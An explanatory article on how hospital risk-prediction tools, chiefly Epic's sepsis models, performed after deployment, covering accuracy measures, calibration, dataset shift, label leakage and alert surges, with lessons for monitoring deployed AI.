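# What post-deployment failures of hospital prediction tools teach about monitoring deployed AI

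## Hospital risk scores and how their accuracy is measured

A hospital prediction tool is software that uses data from patients' electronic records to estimate how likely each patient is to have a particular event, such as sepsis, kidney injury, readmission or death, within a set time. This estimate is the patient's risk score. Some tools calculate it once, for instance before an operation, while others recalculate it every few minutes throughout the patient's stay and notify staff when it gets high. Hospitals have used these tools long enough to see some of them fail, sometimes without any change to the software. Recognising a failure takes some care because the usual measures of accuracy assess different things and can lead to opposite conclusions.

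Sepsis, in which an infection leads to acute, life-threatening organ dysfunction, is an obvious target for prediction. In *Surviving Sepsis Campaign*, the international treatment guidelines, Prescott, Antonelli and colleagues (2026) report about 49 million cases and 13 million deaths a year. Early treatment matters a great deal, but sepsis is hard to diagnose early because the infection may be unconfirmed and failing organs can have other causes.

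### From patient record to alert

The most widely studied sepsis tools in American hospitals come from Epic Systems, which sells electronic record software. Epic released the second version of its sepsis model in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that 731 hospitals were using it by August 2025, while more than 100 health care organisations still ran the first version. Every 15 minutes, the software combines 66 features of a patient's record into a score from 0 to 100. A higher score means a higher risk. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) notes that the score is not an absolute probability, so a score of 30 does not mean a 30% chance of sepsis.

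The software notifies staff only when a patient's score reaches the alert threshold. Each health system sets its own threshold, and Epic suggested 25 as a starting point for evaluation. A lower threshold catches more cases but raises more false alarms.

At UC San Diego, which uses a sepsis model called COMPOSER, alerts go to nurses, who decide whether to involve a physician. Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024) found in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* that the nurses notified a physician about roughly 55% of alerts. If the team then judges sepsis probable, the Society of Critical Care Medicine's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* call for blood cultures and immediate antimicrobial drugs, ideally within an hour. If sepsis is only possible and the patient is not in shock, staff have up to three hours to investigate before giving the drugs.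 A false alert therefore takes up staff time at least, and sometimes leads to antibiotics that the patient did not need.

Researchers judge an alert against the outcome label, which records whether the predicted event later happened. No single test can establish whether a patient had sepsis, so researchers infer the label from the medical record. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as septic if staff had ordered a culture of a body fluid and given antibiotics around the same time, and if the patient's score on a standard scale of organ function had worsened by at least two points. This label does not always match physicians' conclusions when they review the charts. It also leaves out patients whose sepsis nobody treated, so a tool that missed such a patient counts as correct. Because the label depends on what clinicians order, an alert that prompts those orders can change the label, which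 complicates every later measurement. Tuttle and colleagues followed the same consensus definition of sepsis but used a cruder scale of organ function, so the two groups' figures are not strictly comparable.

### Counting right and wrong alerts

Three proportions, calculated from the scores, a threshold and the labels, describe a tool's alerts. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the event for whom the tool raised an alert. Specificity is the share of patients without the event for whom it raised no alert. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that were correct. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, stress that sensitivity and specificity are calculated among patients whose outcome is known, whereas positive predictive value is calculated among patients who triggered an alert. A nurse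 responding to an alert knows that it was raised but does not yet know the outcome.

Take 1,000 patients, of whom 100 will have the event, and a tool with 60% sensitivity and 90% specificity. It raises an alert for 60 of the 100 and misses 40. It also raises an alert for 10% of the other 900, which makes 90 false alerts. Staff see 150 alerts, and 60 of them, or 40%, are right. Now suppose that only 50 of the 1,000 will have the event. The same tool at the same threshold produces 30 true alerts and 95 false ones, and only 24% are right. Nobody has touched the model. In general, if *p* is the share of patients who have the event,

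positive predictive value = (sensitivity × *p*) / (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)).

Sepsis is rarer than either case. Tuttle and colleagues found it in 3.3% of 31,951 stays at three Boston-area hospitals. At a threshold of 25, the Epic model had 62% sensitivity and 87.6% specificity, close to the figures in the example. Only 14.5% of its alerts were correct, or about six false alerts for each true one. Simple scores that use no machine learning also produce mostly false alerts. Prescott and colleagues cite a comparison of screening scores on 221,429 ambulance records. The best performer was a points score called NEWS2, with 73.1% sensitivity and 81.6% specificity, but only 6.5% of its positive results were correct. The guidelines still strongly recommend screening high-risk patients in hospital, and leave the role of AI in screening to future research.

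The worked example shows only the effect of the base rate, because it holds sensitivity and specificity fixed as the event becomes rarer. In real populations, they change too. In the Boston data, 0.7% of patients under 34 had sepsis, and the model had 35% sensitivity and 99% specificity for them. Among patients over 69, 7% had sepsis, and at the same threshold the model had 67% sensitivity and 68% specificity. A larger share of alerts was correct in the younger group (23% against 14%), although sepsis was a tenth as common there. A hospital whose patients change should therefore expect the model's sensitivity and specificity to change along with the base rate.

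Some reassuring figures are of little use when an event is rare. Negative predictive value, the share of patients without an alert who had no event, was 98.5% in Boston, but a tool that never raised an alert would have reached 96.7%.

The value of a tool whose alerts are right 24% of the time depends on how the harm of a false alert compares with the benefit of a true one. Van Calster and colleagues recommend a measure called net benefit, which puts the two on one scale. If a hospital will accept nine false alerts for each true one, a true alert counts as 1 and a false alert as −1/9. With 100 events per 1,000 patients, the example's tool has a net benefit of 60 − 90/9 = 50 per 1,000 patients. With 50 events, its net benefit is 30 − 95/9, or about 19. The tool is still better than having no alerts, which has a net benefit of zero, but it does less than half as much good as before.

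The number of false alarms a hospital will accept for each correct one also determines the risk threshold at which it should act. Among patients whose risk is exactly 10%, nine will not have the event for every one who will, so a hospital that accepts nine false alarms per correct one should act at 10% and above. This works only if patients given a score of 10% really do have a 10% risk.

### Ranking patients and getting the probabilities right

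Studies most often report the AUC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It measures discrimination, meaning how well the scores rank patients. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who had the event had a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who did not. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. Calculating the AUC doesn't require choosing a threshold.

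Wong and colleagues measured the accuracy of the second Epic model over 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. To compare the sites, they set the threshold at each one so that the model would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

| Health system | Visits with sepsis | AUC | Threshold for 60% sensitivity | Specificity | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 83% | 13% |
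| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 88% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 94% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 96% | 20% |

The model ranked patients best at MetroHealth, but a smaller share of its alerts was correct there than in Oregon, where sepsis was more than three times as common. If sepsis had been as common at MetroHealth as in Oregon, about half of MetroHealth's alerts would have been correct, with sensitivity and specificity unchanged. The thresholds also differ widely. The four sites used somewhat different versions of the model because each had tuned it on its own past patients, but a hospital that used another's threshold could easily have caught far more or far fewer cases than it intended.

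All these figures count each visit once. When a tool produces a new score every 15 minutes, analysts can also check the scores throughout a visit, and the results are much worse. In the usual method, which Tuttle and colleagues call patient-level, the analyst takes a septic patient's highest score in the eight hours before onset and any other patient's highest score of the whole stay. That gave an AUC of 0.86. The group then checked, for each hour of each stay, whether sepsis followed a recent high score within eight hours. The AUC dropped to 0.62, and there were 24 false alerts for each true one. The second method comes closer to what staff experience, but its results depend on the time window the analyst chooses. An AUC is hard to interpret without knowing what was counted, and a hospital that switched methods between two reviews could mistake the resulting difference in AUC for a change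 in the model.

Whatever unit is used, AUC depends only on the order of the scores. It does not measure calibration, which is how well predicted probabilities agree with observed event rates. Van Calster and colleagues illustrate this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Dividing all of its probabilities by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged, but even a woman at extreme risk would then fall below any sensible threshold for major surgery.

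A model that ranks patients well can still be of little use in practice if it is poorly calibrated. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, describe a test of two models of ten-year cardiovascular risk on 2 million British patients. The AUCs were nearly equal, 0.771 for QRISK2 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham, but QRISK2 was well calibrated and NICE Framingham overestimated risk. At the customary threshold of 20%, QRISK2 would have selected 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, and NICE Framingham 206, almost twice as many.

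Two numbers summarise calibration. An analyst converts each predicted probability *q* to log-odds, ln(*q*/(1 − *q*)), and then fits a line to the outcomes:

log-odds of the event = *a* + *b* × predicted log-odds.

The calibration slope, *b*, should be 1. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme. *Perioperative risk scores* (Bedford, Redfern and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that predicts a risk near 100% for a group in which 75% of patients have the event, and near 0% for a group in which 25% do. The calibration intercept is the value of *a* with *b* fixed at 1. It should be 0, and a negative value means the model overestimates risk overall.

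In a test on 894 women, ADNEX ranked patients well (AUC 0.91) and the spread of its predictions was about right (slope 0.93), but its predicted risks were too low overall (intercept 0.81). The odds of cancer were about 2.2 times what the model predicted, so a predicted risk of 20% corresponded to an actual risk of roughly 36%.

Predictions can be wrong in part of the range even when the intercept and slope are perfect, so statisticians also plot observed rates against predicted ones. Van Calster and colleagues (2019) mention a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the event and 200 without for such a plot. At Boston's rate of sepsis, collecting 200 cases takes about 6,000 hospital stays, so a small hospital may wait a long time to learn that its probabilities are inaccurate.

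### Dataset shift

Each of these measures describes a model together with a set of patients and a way of recording them, so it can change when any of the three does. Dataset shift is a difference between the data a model was developed on and the data it is used on. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, a letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine* by Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), groups the causes of dataset shift under technology, population and setting, and behaviour. The letter's supplement gives the details of the cases.

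Changes in technology can make a model less accurate even when the patients stay the same. One model, which predicted deaths in intensive care from laboratory tests and vital signs, suddenly performed worse because of a switch in data management software from CareVue to MetaVision. The new software recorded identical measurements slightly differently, so the relationships the model relied on no longer held. The model worked with both products after researchers changed the form of its input.

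The population or setting often changes when a tool moves to a new hospital. Researchers at a university hospital built a model to predict outcomes in rheumatoid arthritis, and it had an AUC of 0.91 there. At a public safety-net hospital, which serves patients regardless of their ability to pay, its AUC was 0.74. The population can also change while a tool stays at the same hospital. This happened at the University of Michigan's hospital, which switched off its Epic sepsis alert in April 2020, early in the Covid-19 pandemic.

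Behaviour is the least visible of these causes, because it can change the labels as well as the inputs. When the US Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services introduced new diagnosis codes and payment groups for sepsis, recorded cases of severe sepsis rose 2.8-fold almost immediately, and the reported mortality of these patients fell. The change was too sudden to reflect a change in illness; hospitals had begun to record sepsis differently. A model that had learned from the old codes would have looked badly calibrated against the new ones, even if it was still as good at finding sick patients.

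A hospital that maintains a prediction tool therefore has to notice such changes, identify which kind has occurred, and decide whether to adjust the tool or switch it off. This is made easier by the fact that the tool predicts one specified event, and the record usually shows within days or weeks whether that event happened. A general-purpose model, such as a large language model, is released for many tasks that its developer doesn't specify in advance, and for most of them nobody records the outcome. The questions are which practices for monitoring deployed models have worked in hospitals, and which of those could work for general-purpose models after their release.

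## The Epic sepsis alert: weak accuracy, then a surge of alerts in 2020

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and it became the best-documented case of a hospital prediction tool failing in use. At the University of Michigan, the model was poor at telling patients with sepsis from other patients, even in the earliest records that researchers checked. A separate problem appeared in the spring of 2020, when the number of alerts rose sharply across many hospitals and Michigan switched its alert off.

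Later accounts often merge the model's weak accuracy with the 2020 surge in alerts. Mayo Clinic Platform's *Early Recognition of Sepsis Looks Much More Doable Now* (2022), for example, attributes a large fall in the algorithm's predictive value to changes in patient demographics during the Covid-19 pandemic. It cites an analysis by the news site STAT, which tested replicas trained on Epic-like inputs. But the researchers who found low accuracy in Epic's own model at Michigan used records ending in October 2019, months before the pandemic.

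### Weak accuracy from the start

The model was a penalised logistic regression. It added up weighted items from the patient's record and converted the total into a score from 0 to 100. During training, a penalty kept the weights small to keep the model from fitting chance patterns. According to *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024), Epic developed the model on pooled data from three health care organisations, which did not include Michigan.

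*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the model's scores with outcomes in 38,455 stays at Michigan's academic hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, or 7%. The model's AUC was 0.63. Epic's internal documents listed an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

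Michigan's alert threshold was 6, within the range of 5 to 8 that Epic suggested for this version. In the study, 6,971 patients, or 18%, reached it. Of these, 843 (12%) had sepsis. The model missed another 1,709 patients with sepsis, so its sensitivity was 33%.

An alert is most useful for a patient whom staff would otherwise treat late. The researchers therefore counted the septic patients whom the model had flagged and who had not received antibiotics in time. They found 183, about one in 38 of all the patients flagged. These 183 were 7% of all septic patients, including those whom clinicians had treated promptly. MedCity News' *Popular sepsis prediction model works ‘substantially worse’ than claimed, researchers find* (2021) misreported this figure, saying that the model had identified 7% of the patients whose sepsis a clinician had missed.

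Drift does not explain the model's weak accuracy. Epic released the model in 2018 and the study's records begin in December of that year, so there was little time for its accuracy to decline. Staff reactions to the alert don't explain the result either, because the researchers excluded stays in which a live alert could have appeared.

A better explanation is that Epic and the Michigan researchers measured different things. Karandeep Singh, a co-author who also headed the hospital's clinical AI committee, explained the differences in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals and departments use inconsistently. It had also dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. The model had therefore learned to predict which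 cases of sepsis clinicians would recognise, and when. Singh objected that hospitals buy a sepsis alert to find the cases clinicians have not yet recognised, though he did not accuse Epic of miscalculating.

Epic disputed the findings, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company called the configuration hypothetical and said the researchers had skipped the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. It considered a threshold of 6 suitable for a rapid response team that wanted to catch more possible cases, but thought attending physicians and nurses would need a higher one. Epic also said the model would probably have identified 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed.

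The reply about thresholds is only partly convincing. A higher threshold would have reduced the false alarms, but it would also have lowered the sensitivity, which was already only 33%. It would not have changed the AUC, which does not depend on a threshold. Michigan's own operations committee had also chosen the threshold of 6 for live alerts. The point about the 183 patients is fairer. Whether they justify the alert depends on whether a hospital has the staff to assess 38 patients for each one.

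Epic also cited a preprint from the University of Colorado's health system, in which Epic's model beat the early warning score already in use there. Results varied widely between hospitals. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combines three studies with a total of 922,754 cases and gives a pooled AUC of 0.65, close to Michigan's figure. Nearly all of the variation between the results reflected real differences rather than chance.

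Most of those cases come from a research letter by Lyons and colleagues, which covered nine hospitals from January 2020 to June 2022. According to Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model did worse at hospitals where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several other conditions. Lyons and colleagues suggest that sepsis is harder to distinguish from other illness in patients who are already very sick.

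The Michigan paper came out in June 2021, two and a half years after the earliest records it used. By then 170 of Epic's customers, with hundreds of hospitals between them, were using the model, and the researchers described their study as the first independent validation. It took so long partly because a missed case produces no alert, so staff cannot see it as they can a false alarm. MedCity News quoted a podcast interview in which Anand Habib, a physician in San Francisco, described false alarms for a patient whose lung disease caused breathlessness and a rapid heart rate. Sepsis warnings for that patient seemed to appear two or three times a day. To find 1,709 missed cases, the researchers had to compare stored scores with the records of thousands of completed stays.

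### Scoring patients whom clinicians are already treating

Even an AUC of 0.63 may overstate how much the model could have helped. Clinicians often start treating sepsis before the patient meets the formal criteria, and a score that rises after treatment has begun gives them no new information. Kamran and colleagues tested how much of the model's accuracy came from such scores. They analyzed 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan between October 2018 and December 2020, of which 4.9% involved sepsis. In 85% of the septic stays, a clinician had ordered antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (a blood test that doctors use when they suspect sepsis) before the patient met the criteria.

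The researchers then calculated the model's accuracy three times with the same alert threshold of 6, each time using each patient's highest score up to a different point in the stay.

| Scores counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Scores before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Scores before the criteria and before any of the four orders | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

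The model looked better at Michigan than in Epic's own documents when every score was counted, but it ranked patients no better than chance when only scores from before any sign of treatment were used. The share of alerts that were correct in that second analysis was about the same as the share of all patients who had sepsis, so staff could have done as well by picking patients at random.

The likely mechanism is what researchers call label leakage. The model used antibiotic orders as an input, so its score went up when a doctor suspected sepsis and ordered antibiotics. Anyone who later checked the scores against the outcomes would credit the model with a prediction that the doctor had made.

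Leakage explains only part of the fall, since any model has less data early in a stay. The typical septic patient's record held 22 orders at the first sign of treatment and 79 by the time the patient met the criteria. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no clinicians' orders. Its AUC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, while Epic's fell by 0.15. This suggests, very roughly, that more than half of Epic's drop came from having to predict earlier and the rest from relying on what clinicians had done.

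The test is also strict. A doctor who orders a lactate test suspects something but may not have decided to treat sepsis, so an alert then could still speed up treatment. When the researchers ignored the diagnostic tests and counted every score up to the first order for antibiotics or fluids, the AUC rose from 0.47 to 0.55, which is still only slightly better than chance.

After the paper appeared, an Epic spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review that other organisations had studied the same model in clinical settings, with different workflows, and published positive results for patients. Some had, including MetroHealth in Cleveland, where a randomised trial in the emergency department sent the model's warnings to pharmacists as well as the treating clinicians to get antibiotics to patients sooner. Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research* presented the study,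 from MetroHealth and Case Western Reserve University, as evidence that such warnings improve care.

The largest reported benefit has weaker support. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) discusses a study that compared one hospital before and after it introduced the alert, and found that the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis were 44% lower afterward. That study identified septic patients from billing codes. If the alert led staff to look harder for sepsis and record milder cases, the death rate among recorded cases would have fallen even if treatment had not improved. Kamran and colleagues cite another study, which found that the alert did not change how soon emergency patients with sepsis received antibiotics.

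These results do not contradict the low AUC at Michigan. A trial tests the alert together with the people who respond to it, and a warning that also reaches a pharmacist may get drugs to the patient faster even when the doctor already suspects sepsis. The model's accuracy also varied between sites, and its AUC was 0.77 in the emergency department of a safety-net hospital. A hospital could reasonably have kept the alert because of good results in a local trial, but not because of the vendor's AUC.

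### The surge in alerts in spring 2020

*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted alerts at hospitals in four health systems: Michigan, NYU Langone in New York, Mass General Brigham in Boston and BJC HealthCare in St Louis. It applied a threshold of 6 at every hospital, counted at most one alert per patient per day, and aligned the hospitals by the date of each system's first Covid-19 case. The totals therefore show how many alerts this common rule would have produced, and staff at each hospital may have seen a different number.

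From three weeks before the first case to three weeks after it, the number of patients in the hospitals fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634, while the model's daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. There were then about 2.2 times as many alerts per patient. Two weeks later, the model was producing 1,504 alerts a day, and nearly a quarter of patients triggered one. The share of patients with alerts rose at most of the larger hospitals, while the smaller ones varied.

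Hospitals had cancelled elective operations, which removed many of their healthier patients and left a sicker group, but this can explain only part of the change. Even if none of the missing patients would have triggered an alert, the total would have stayed at 953 a day, and the share of patients with an alert would have risen from 9% to 14%. Instead, the share rose to 21% and the total rose by 410 alerts a day. Those extra alerts must have come from an increase in the number of patients with high scores, and Covid-19 patients are the likely source. More than a quarter of those in hospital during the first wave needed intensive care or died, so many of the high scores may have been justified.

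The other explanation is that the alerts had become less accurate. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, which Singh co-wrote, describes Michigan's alerts in this period as spurious. It argues that the pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, because fevers that would once have suggested a bacterial infection were now often due to a virus.

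Deciding between these explanations requires knowing what share of the alerts was correct before and after the first Covid-19 cases. Wong, Cao and colleagues did not measure accuracy, and they treat both explanations as possible. The research letter by Lyons and colleagues offers some indirect evidence. According to Kamran and colleagues, the letter reported that the model ranked patients about equally well whether or not they had Covid-19, despite a large difference in the number of alerts. This suggests that the pandemic did not destroy the model's limited ability to rank patients, but the alerts may still have become less trustworthy. If Covid-19 raised the scores of patients with and without sepsis alike, the AUC would hardly change, but many more patients without sepsis would cross a fixed threshold.

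The two explanations also overlap, because a sicker population is a form of dataset shift. The evidence fits a change in the patients that made the old threshold unsuitable but left the model's ability to rank patients by risk largely unchanged. Most of the alerts may have been spurious, but the published counts do not establish this.

Even a correct alert takes nurses time to answer, and hospitals had designed their responses around bacterial sepsis, so the usual steps might not have suited a patient with Covid-19. Singh recalled in the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that nurses had reported a volume of alerts that "felt untenable". Michigan stopped the alerts in April 2020, between three and four weeks after the hospital admitted its first Covid-19 patient.

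Published accounts differ on whether the hospital stopped using the model permanently or temporarily. According to the July 2021 letter on dataset shift, the hospital's AI committee decided to "decommission" the model. According to the 24-hospital study, published that November with Singh again among the authors, the university "paused" the alerts. Later evidence shows that it was a pause. When the 24-hospital study came out, Singh said, in the present tense, that Michigan used a threshold of 6 for its inpatient alerts. The validation of the second version by Wong, Currey and colleagues confirms that every hospital it covered, including Michigan, was using the original model for live alerts until it switched to the new one, which Michigan did in November 2024.

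The alerts had therefore resumed before then, probably by late 2021, so Michigan was still relying on the first version more than three years after its own researchers had published an AUC of 0.63 for it. The pause had addressed the number of alerts but not the model's accuracy, which remained a problem after the alerts resumed.

Staff noticed the surge far sooner than anyone noticed the weak accuracy. Nurses could feel the extra work within weeks, without knowing which patients turned out to have sepsis. They could not tell from the workload whether a smaller share of the alerts was right, or whether the same thing was happening at other hospitals. The count across 24 hospitals appeared 19 months after Michigan's pause, and Epic declined to comment on it, according to Healthcare IT News' *Epic-generated sepsis alerts increased during COVID-19, study shows*.

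### The rebuilt model

Epic began work on a new version in February 2021, four months before the Michigan validation came out, and released it in August 2022, the company told Becker's Hospital Review for *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (2022). Dutta and colleagues date the release to November. The new version is a gradient-boosted tree model, which adds together the outputs of many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of those before it. Epic also changed the outcome label used in training from billing codes to Sepsis-3, the international consensus definition of sepsis. The company said this definition did not exist when it developed its first model. The definition appeared in 2016, two years before Epic released that model.

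The other main change was that Epic now recommended training the model on a hospital's own data before clinical use, according to documents described in STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*. This addressed the complaint that a single set of weights had not suited every hospital.

Wong, Currey and colleagues made the fairest comparison of the two versions, because both models scored the same patients at four health systems. The new version triggered the alerts while the old one ran silently. The new version did better at every site and every threshold, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. When the researchers counted only scores from before the clinician's first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, the new version's AUC ranged from 0.80 to 0.90, a much smaller drop than Kamran and colleagues had found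 for the original.

Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from the first hour of a visit if there is no blood count yet. The model therefore cannot help patients who meet the sepsis criteria in that time, and the researchers excluded them from the results. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all septic patients. If they are counted as missed, the 60% sensitivity that the researchers set for the comparison drops to about 42%.

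At Mass General Brigham, Dutta and colleagues ran the new version silently at nine hospitals from March to August 2024, so the alerts could not influence clinicians. Over 198,494 visits, the AUC was 0.89 for Sepsis-3, the definition on which the model had been trained, and 0.85 and 0.94 for two other definitions of sepsis. These numbers are high partly because 68% of the visits were by emergency patients who went home, most of whom are easy to tell from septic patients. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUC for Sepsis-3 was 0.75. That group is closer to the one in the first Michigan validation, which covered only hospital stays.

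Dutta and colleagues also repeated the test of scores from before treatment. For Sepsis-3, the AUC did not fall when they stopped counting scores at the first blood culture or the first intravenous antibiotic, but it fell to 0.75 when they stopped at the first lactate test. They conclude that accuracy did not fall significantly before clinicians recognised sepsis. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the lactate result, although the new version clearly depends less on treatment than the old one.

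False alarms remain the main problem. At a threshold of 9, which gave the best balance between sensitivity and specificity for Sepsis-3, the new version caught 82% of septic patients, with a median warning of 3.4 hours. It also flagged 21% of all visits, and only 11% of the flagged patients had sepsis. Even at the highest thresholds, no more than half of the flagged patients had it. Neither study was designed to measure whether the new alerts improved patient outcomes.

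## Slow drift and broken inputs over years of use

Epic's first sepsis model was inaccurate from the start, so it shows little about how an accurate model's performance changes over time. Researchers study this by leaving a model unchanged and comparing its predictions with outcomes year after year. Most use stored records, building a model on old admissions and then scoring later ones as if the model had been in use. Clinicians never see these scores, so they can't react to them in ways that change the outcomes. But such studies miss faults that arise only in a live system, and they usually leave out updates a hospital might have made.

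### Stable ranking, growing overprediction

For *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury* (2017), Davis, Lasko and colleagues built seven models to estimate a patient's risk of developing acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, while in hospital. They trained the models on 2003 admissions to US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) hospitals and tested them on stored records from the next nine years. The methods ranged from regression to neural networks and random forests, which average the results of many decision trees.

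According to *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023), seven models that predicted kidney injury ranked patients about as well at the end of the study period as at the beginning, with AUCs of roughly 0.75. But all seven came to overpredict risk. The share of patients who developed kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%, so a model that kept predicting 7.7% on average would have forecast about 24% more injuries than occurred. The overprediction kept growing in the regression models but stayed small in the random forest and the neural network.

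A companion study, also on stored VA records, tested models that predict death within 30 days of admission. *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models* (Davis, 2017), a thesis that covers both studies, reports that these models also kept their ability to rank patients by risk but lost calibration. This time, a penalised regression, the same type of model as Epic's first sepsis model, drifted about as little as the random forest, so resistance to drift is not limited to more complex methods.

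Nobody updated these models during the test. By contrast, the VA has recalibrated its own mortality model annually and uses it to compare hospitals, according to *Risk-Adjusting Mortality in the Nationwide Veterans Affairs Healthcare System*. The studies by Davis and colleagues therefore show how far a model drifts when nobody updates it, which may be much further than a maintained model would drift.

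EuroSCORE, which estimates a patient's risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery, drifted even further while surgeons were using it. Van Calster and colleagues describe an analysis of 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start, the score predicted that 5.6% of patients would die, and 4.1% did. By the end, it predicted 7.6%, which was 2.7 times the actual rate of 2.8%. Its AUC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85, with no systematic decline.

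An error this large matters to anyone who uses the score to judge surgical results, because by 2011 a hospital with typical patients and twice the average death rate would still have had fewer deaths than EuroSCORE predicted.

Its replacement, EuroSCORE II, came much closer to the actual death rate. *Prospective validation of the EuroSCORE II risk model* followed 2,296 patients at a Dutch hospital from 2012 to 2014, of whom 2.4% died. The median predicted risk of death was 10.7% with the logistic version of the older score and 1.6% with EuroSCORE II. The study concludes that the new score underestimated deaths, but a median is a poor basis for that because a few patients have very high risks, which probably put the average prediction above 1.6%.

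### A veterans' risk score in live use

Few long-run studies follow a tool that staff are using. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) is an exception. It examines the VA's Care Assessment Needs score, which estimates the probability that a veteran in primary care will go into hospital or die within 90 days. The VA built this version on 2016 data, introduced it in January 2019 and updates each veteran's score weekly. The researchers applied the original formula to about 5.5 million veterans each December from 2016 to 2020, so the 2016 to 2018 data predate the tool's introduction.

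Between 2016 and 2020, the AUC remained stable, but the share of veterans in the top tenth of scores who were then hospitalized or died fell from 18.3% to 14.3%. Kolla and colleagues call this performance drift, although almost all of it follows from a fall in the overall event rate, from 3.8% to 3.0%. The score is a percentile, so the top tenth contains the same number of people even when fewer have events. It included about 48% of the veterans who had an event in both years. If that percentage had not changed at all, the event rate in the top tenth would still have fallen to 14.4%.

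The probabilities behind the percentiles did become less accurate. The average predicted risk was 3.7% at both the start and the end of the study, but by 2020 the model was overpredicting risk by about a quarter.

Kolla and colleagues attribute most of the change to the Covid-19 pandemic. They found no significant drift between the 2016 and 2018 scores, but some between the 2019 and 2020 scores. Neither comparison covers the largest drop, from about 18% of flags being correct for the December 2018 scores to 15.7% for the December 2019 scores. Follow-up for the December 2019 scores ended in March 2020, so the pandemic could have affected only the last few weeks. Something else probably contributed, perhaps a change in how veterans used hospitals or in how the VA recorded admissions. Staff had also been acting on the scores since January 2019 and may have prevented some of the predicted events.

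### A change of diagnosis codes

Ranking can fail too, and a broken input can make it fail quickly. In 2022 STAT and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested how the performance of sepsis models would change over time (Yang, Karstens and colleagues, *AI Gone Astray*). They had no access to the commercial software, so they trained replicas on the kinds of input that two vendors, Epic and Dascena, had published for their models. They used intensive care records of about 50,000 patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, from 2008 to 2019.

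The researchers trained each replica on some of the patients treated in 2008–2010. They then used it to predict sepsis six hours ahead for the remaining patients from those years and for everyone treated later. For each set of inputs, they trained a logistic regression and a recurrent neural network, which processes a patient's measurements hour by hour and carries information forward. The table gives the AUC for each period.

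| Inputs | Model | 2008–2010 | 2011–2013 | 2014–2016 | 2017–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epic-like | Recurrent network | 0.729 | 0.723 | 0.578 | 0.525 |
| Epic-like | Logistic regression | 0.706 | 0.701 | 0.679 | 0.626 |
| Epic-like, no diagnosis codes | Recurrent network | 0.716 | 0.731 | 0.721 | 0.671 |
| Epic-like, no diagnosis codes | Logistic regression | 0.715 | 0.702 | 0.692 | 0.633 |
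| Dascena-like (vital signs and age) | Recurrent network | 0.723 | 0.726 | 0.730 | 0.707 |
| Dascena-like (vital signs and age) | Logistic regression | 0.687 | 0.696 | 0.682 | 0.640 |

In October 2015 the hospital switched from ICD-9 to ICD-10, a newer version of the international coding system for diagnoses. The Epic-like models used codes for nine chronic conditions, such as diabetes and heart failure, and had learned only the ICD-9 versions. By 2017–2019 the recurrent network ranked patients little better than chance. When the researchers retrained it without the codes, its AUC fell by 0.045 over the whole period, compared with 0.204 when it used them.

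When the network was trained on patients from all the years together, its AUC was 0.787 with the codes and 0.783 without them, so by using the codes its developers would have accepted a serious weakness for almost no gain.

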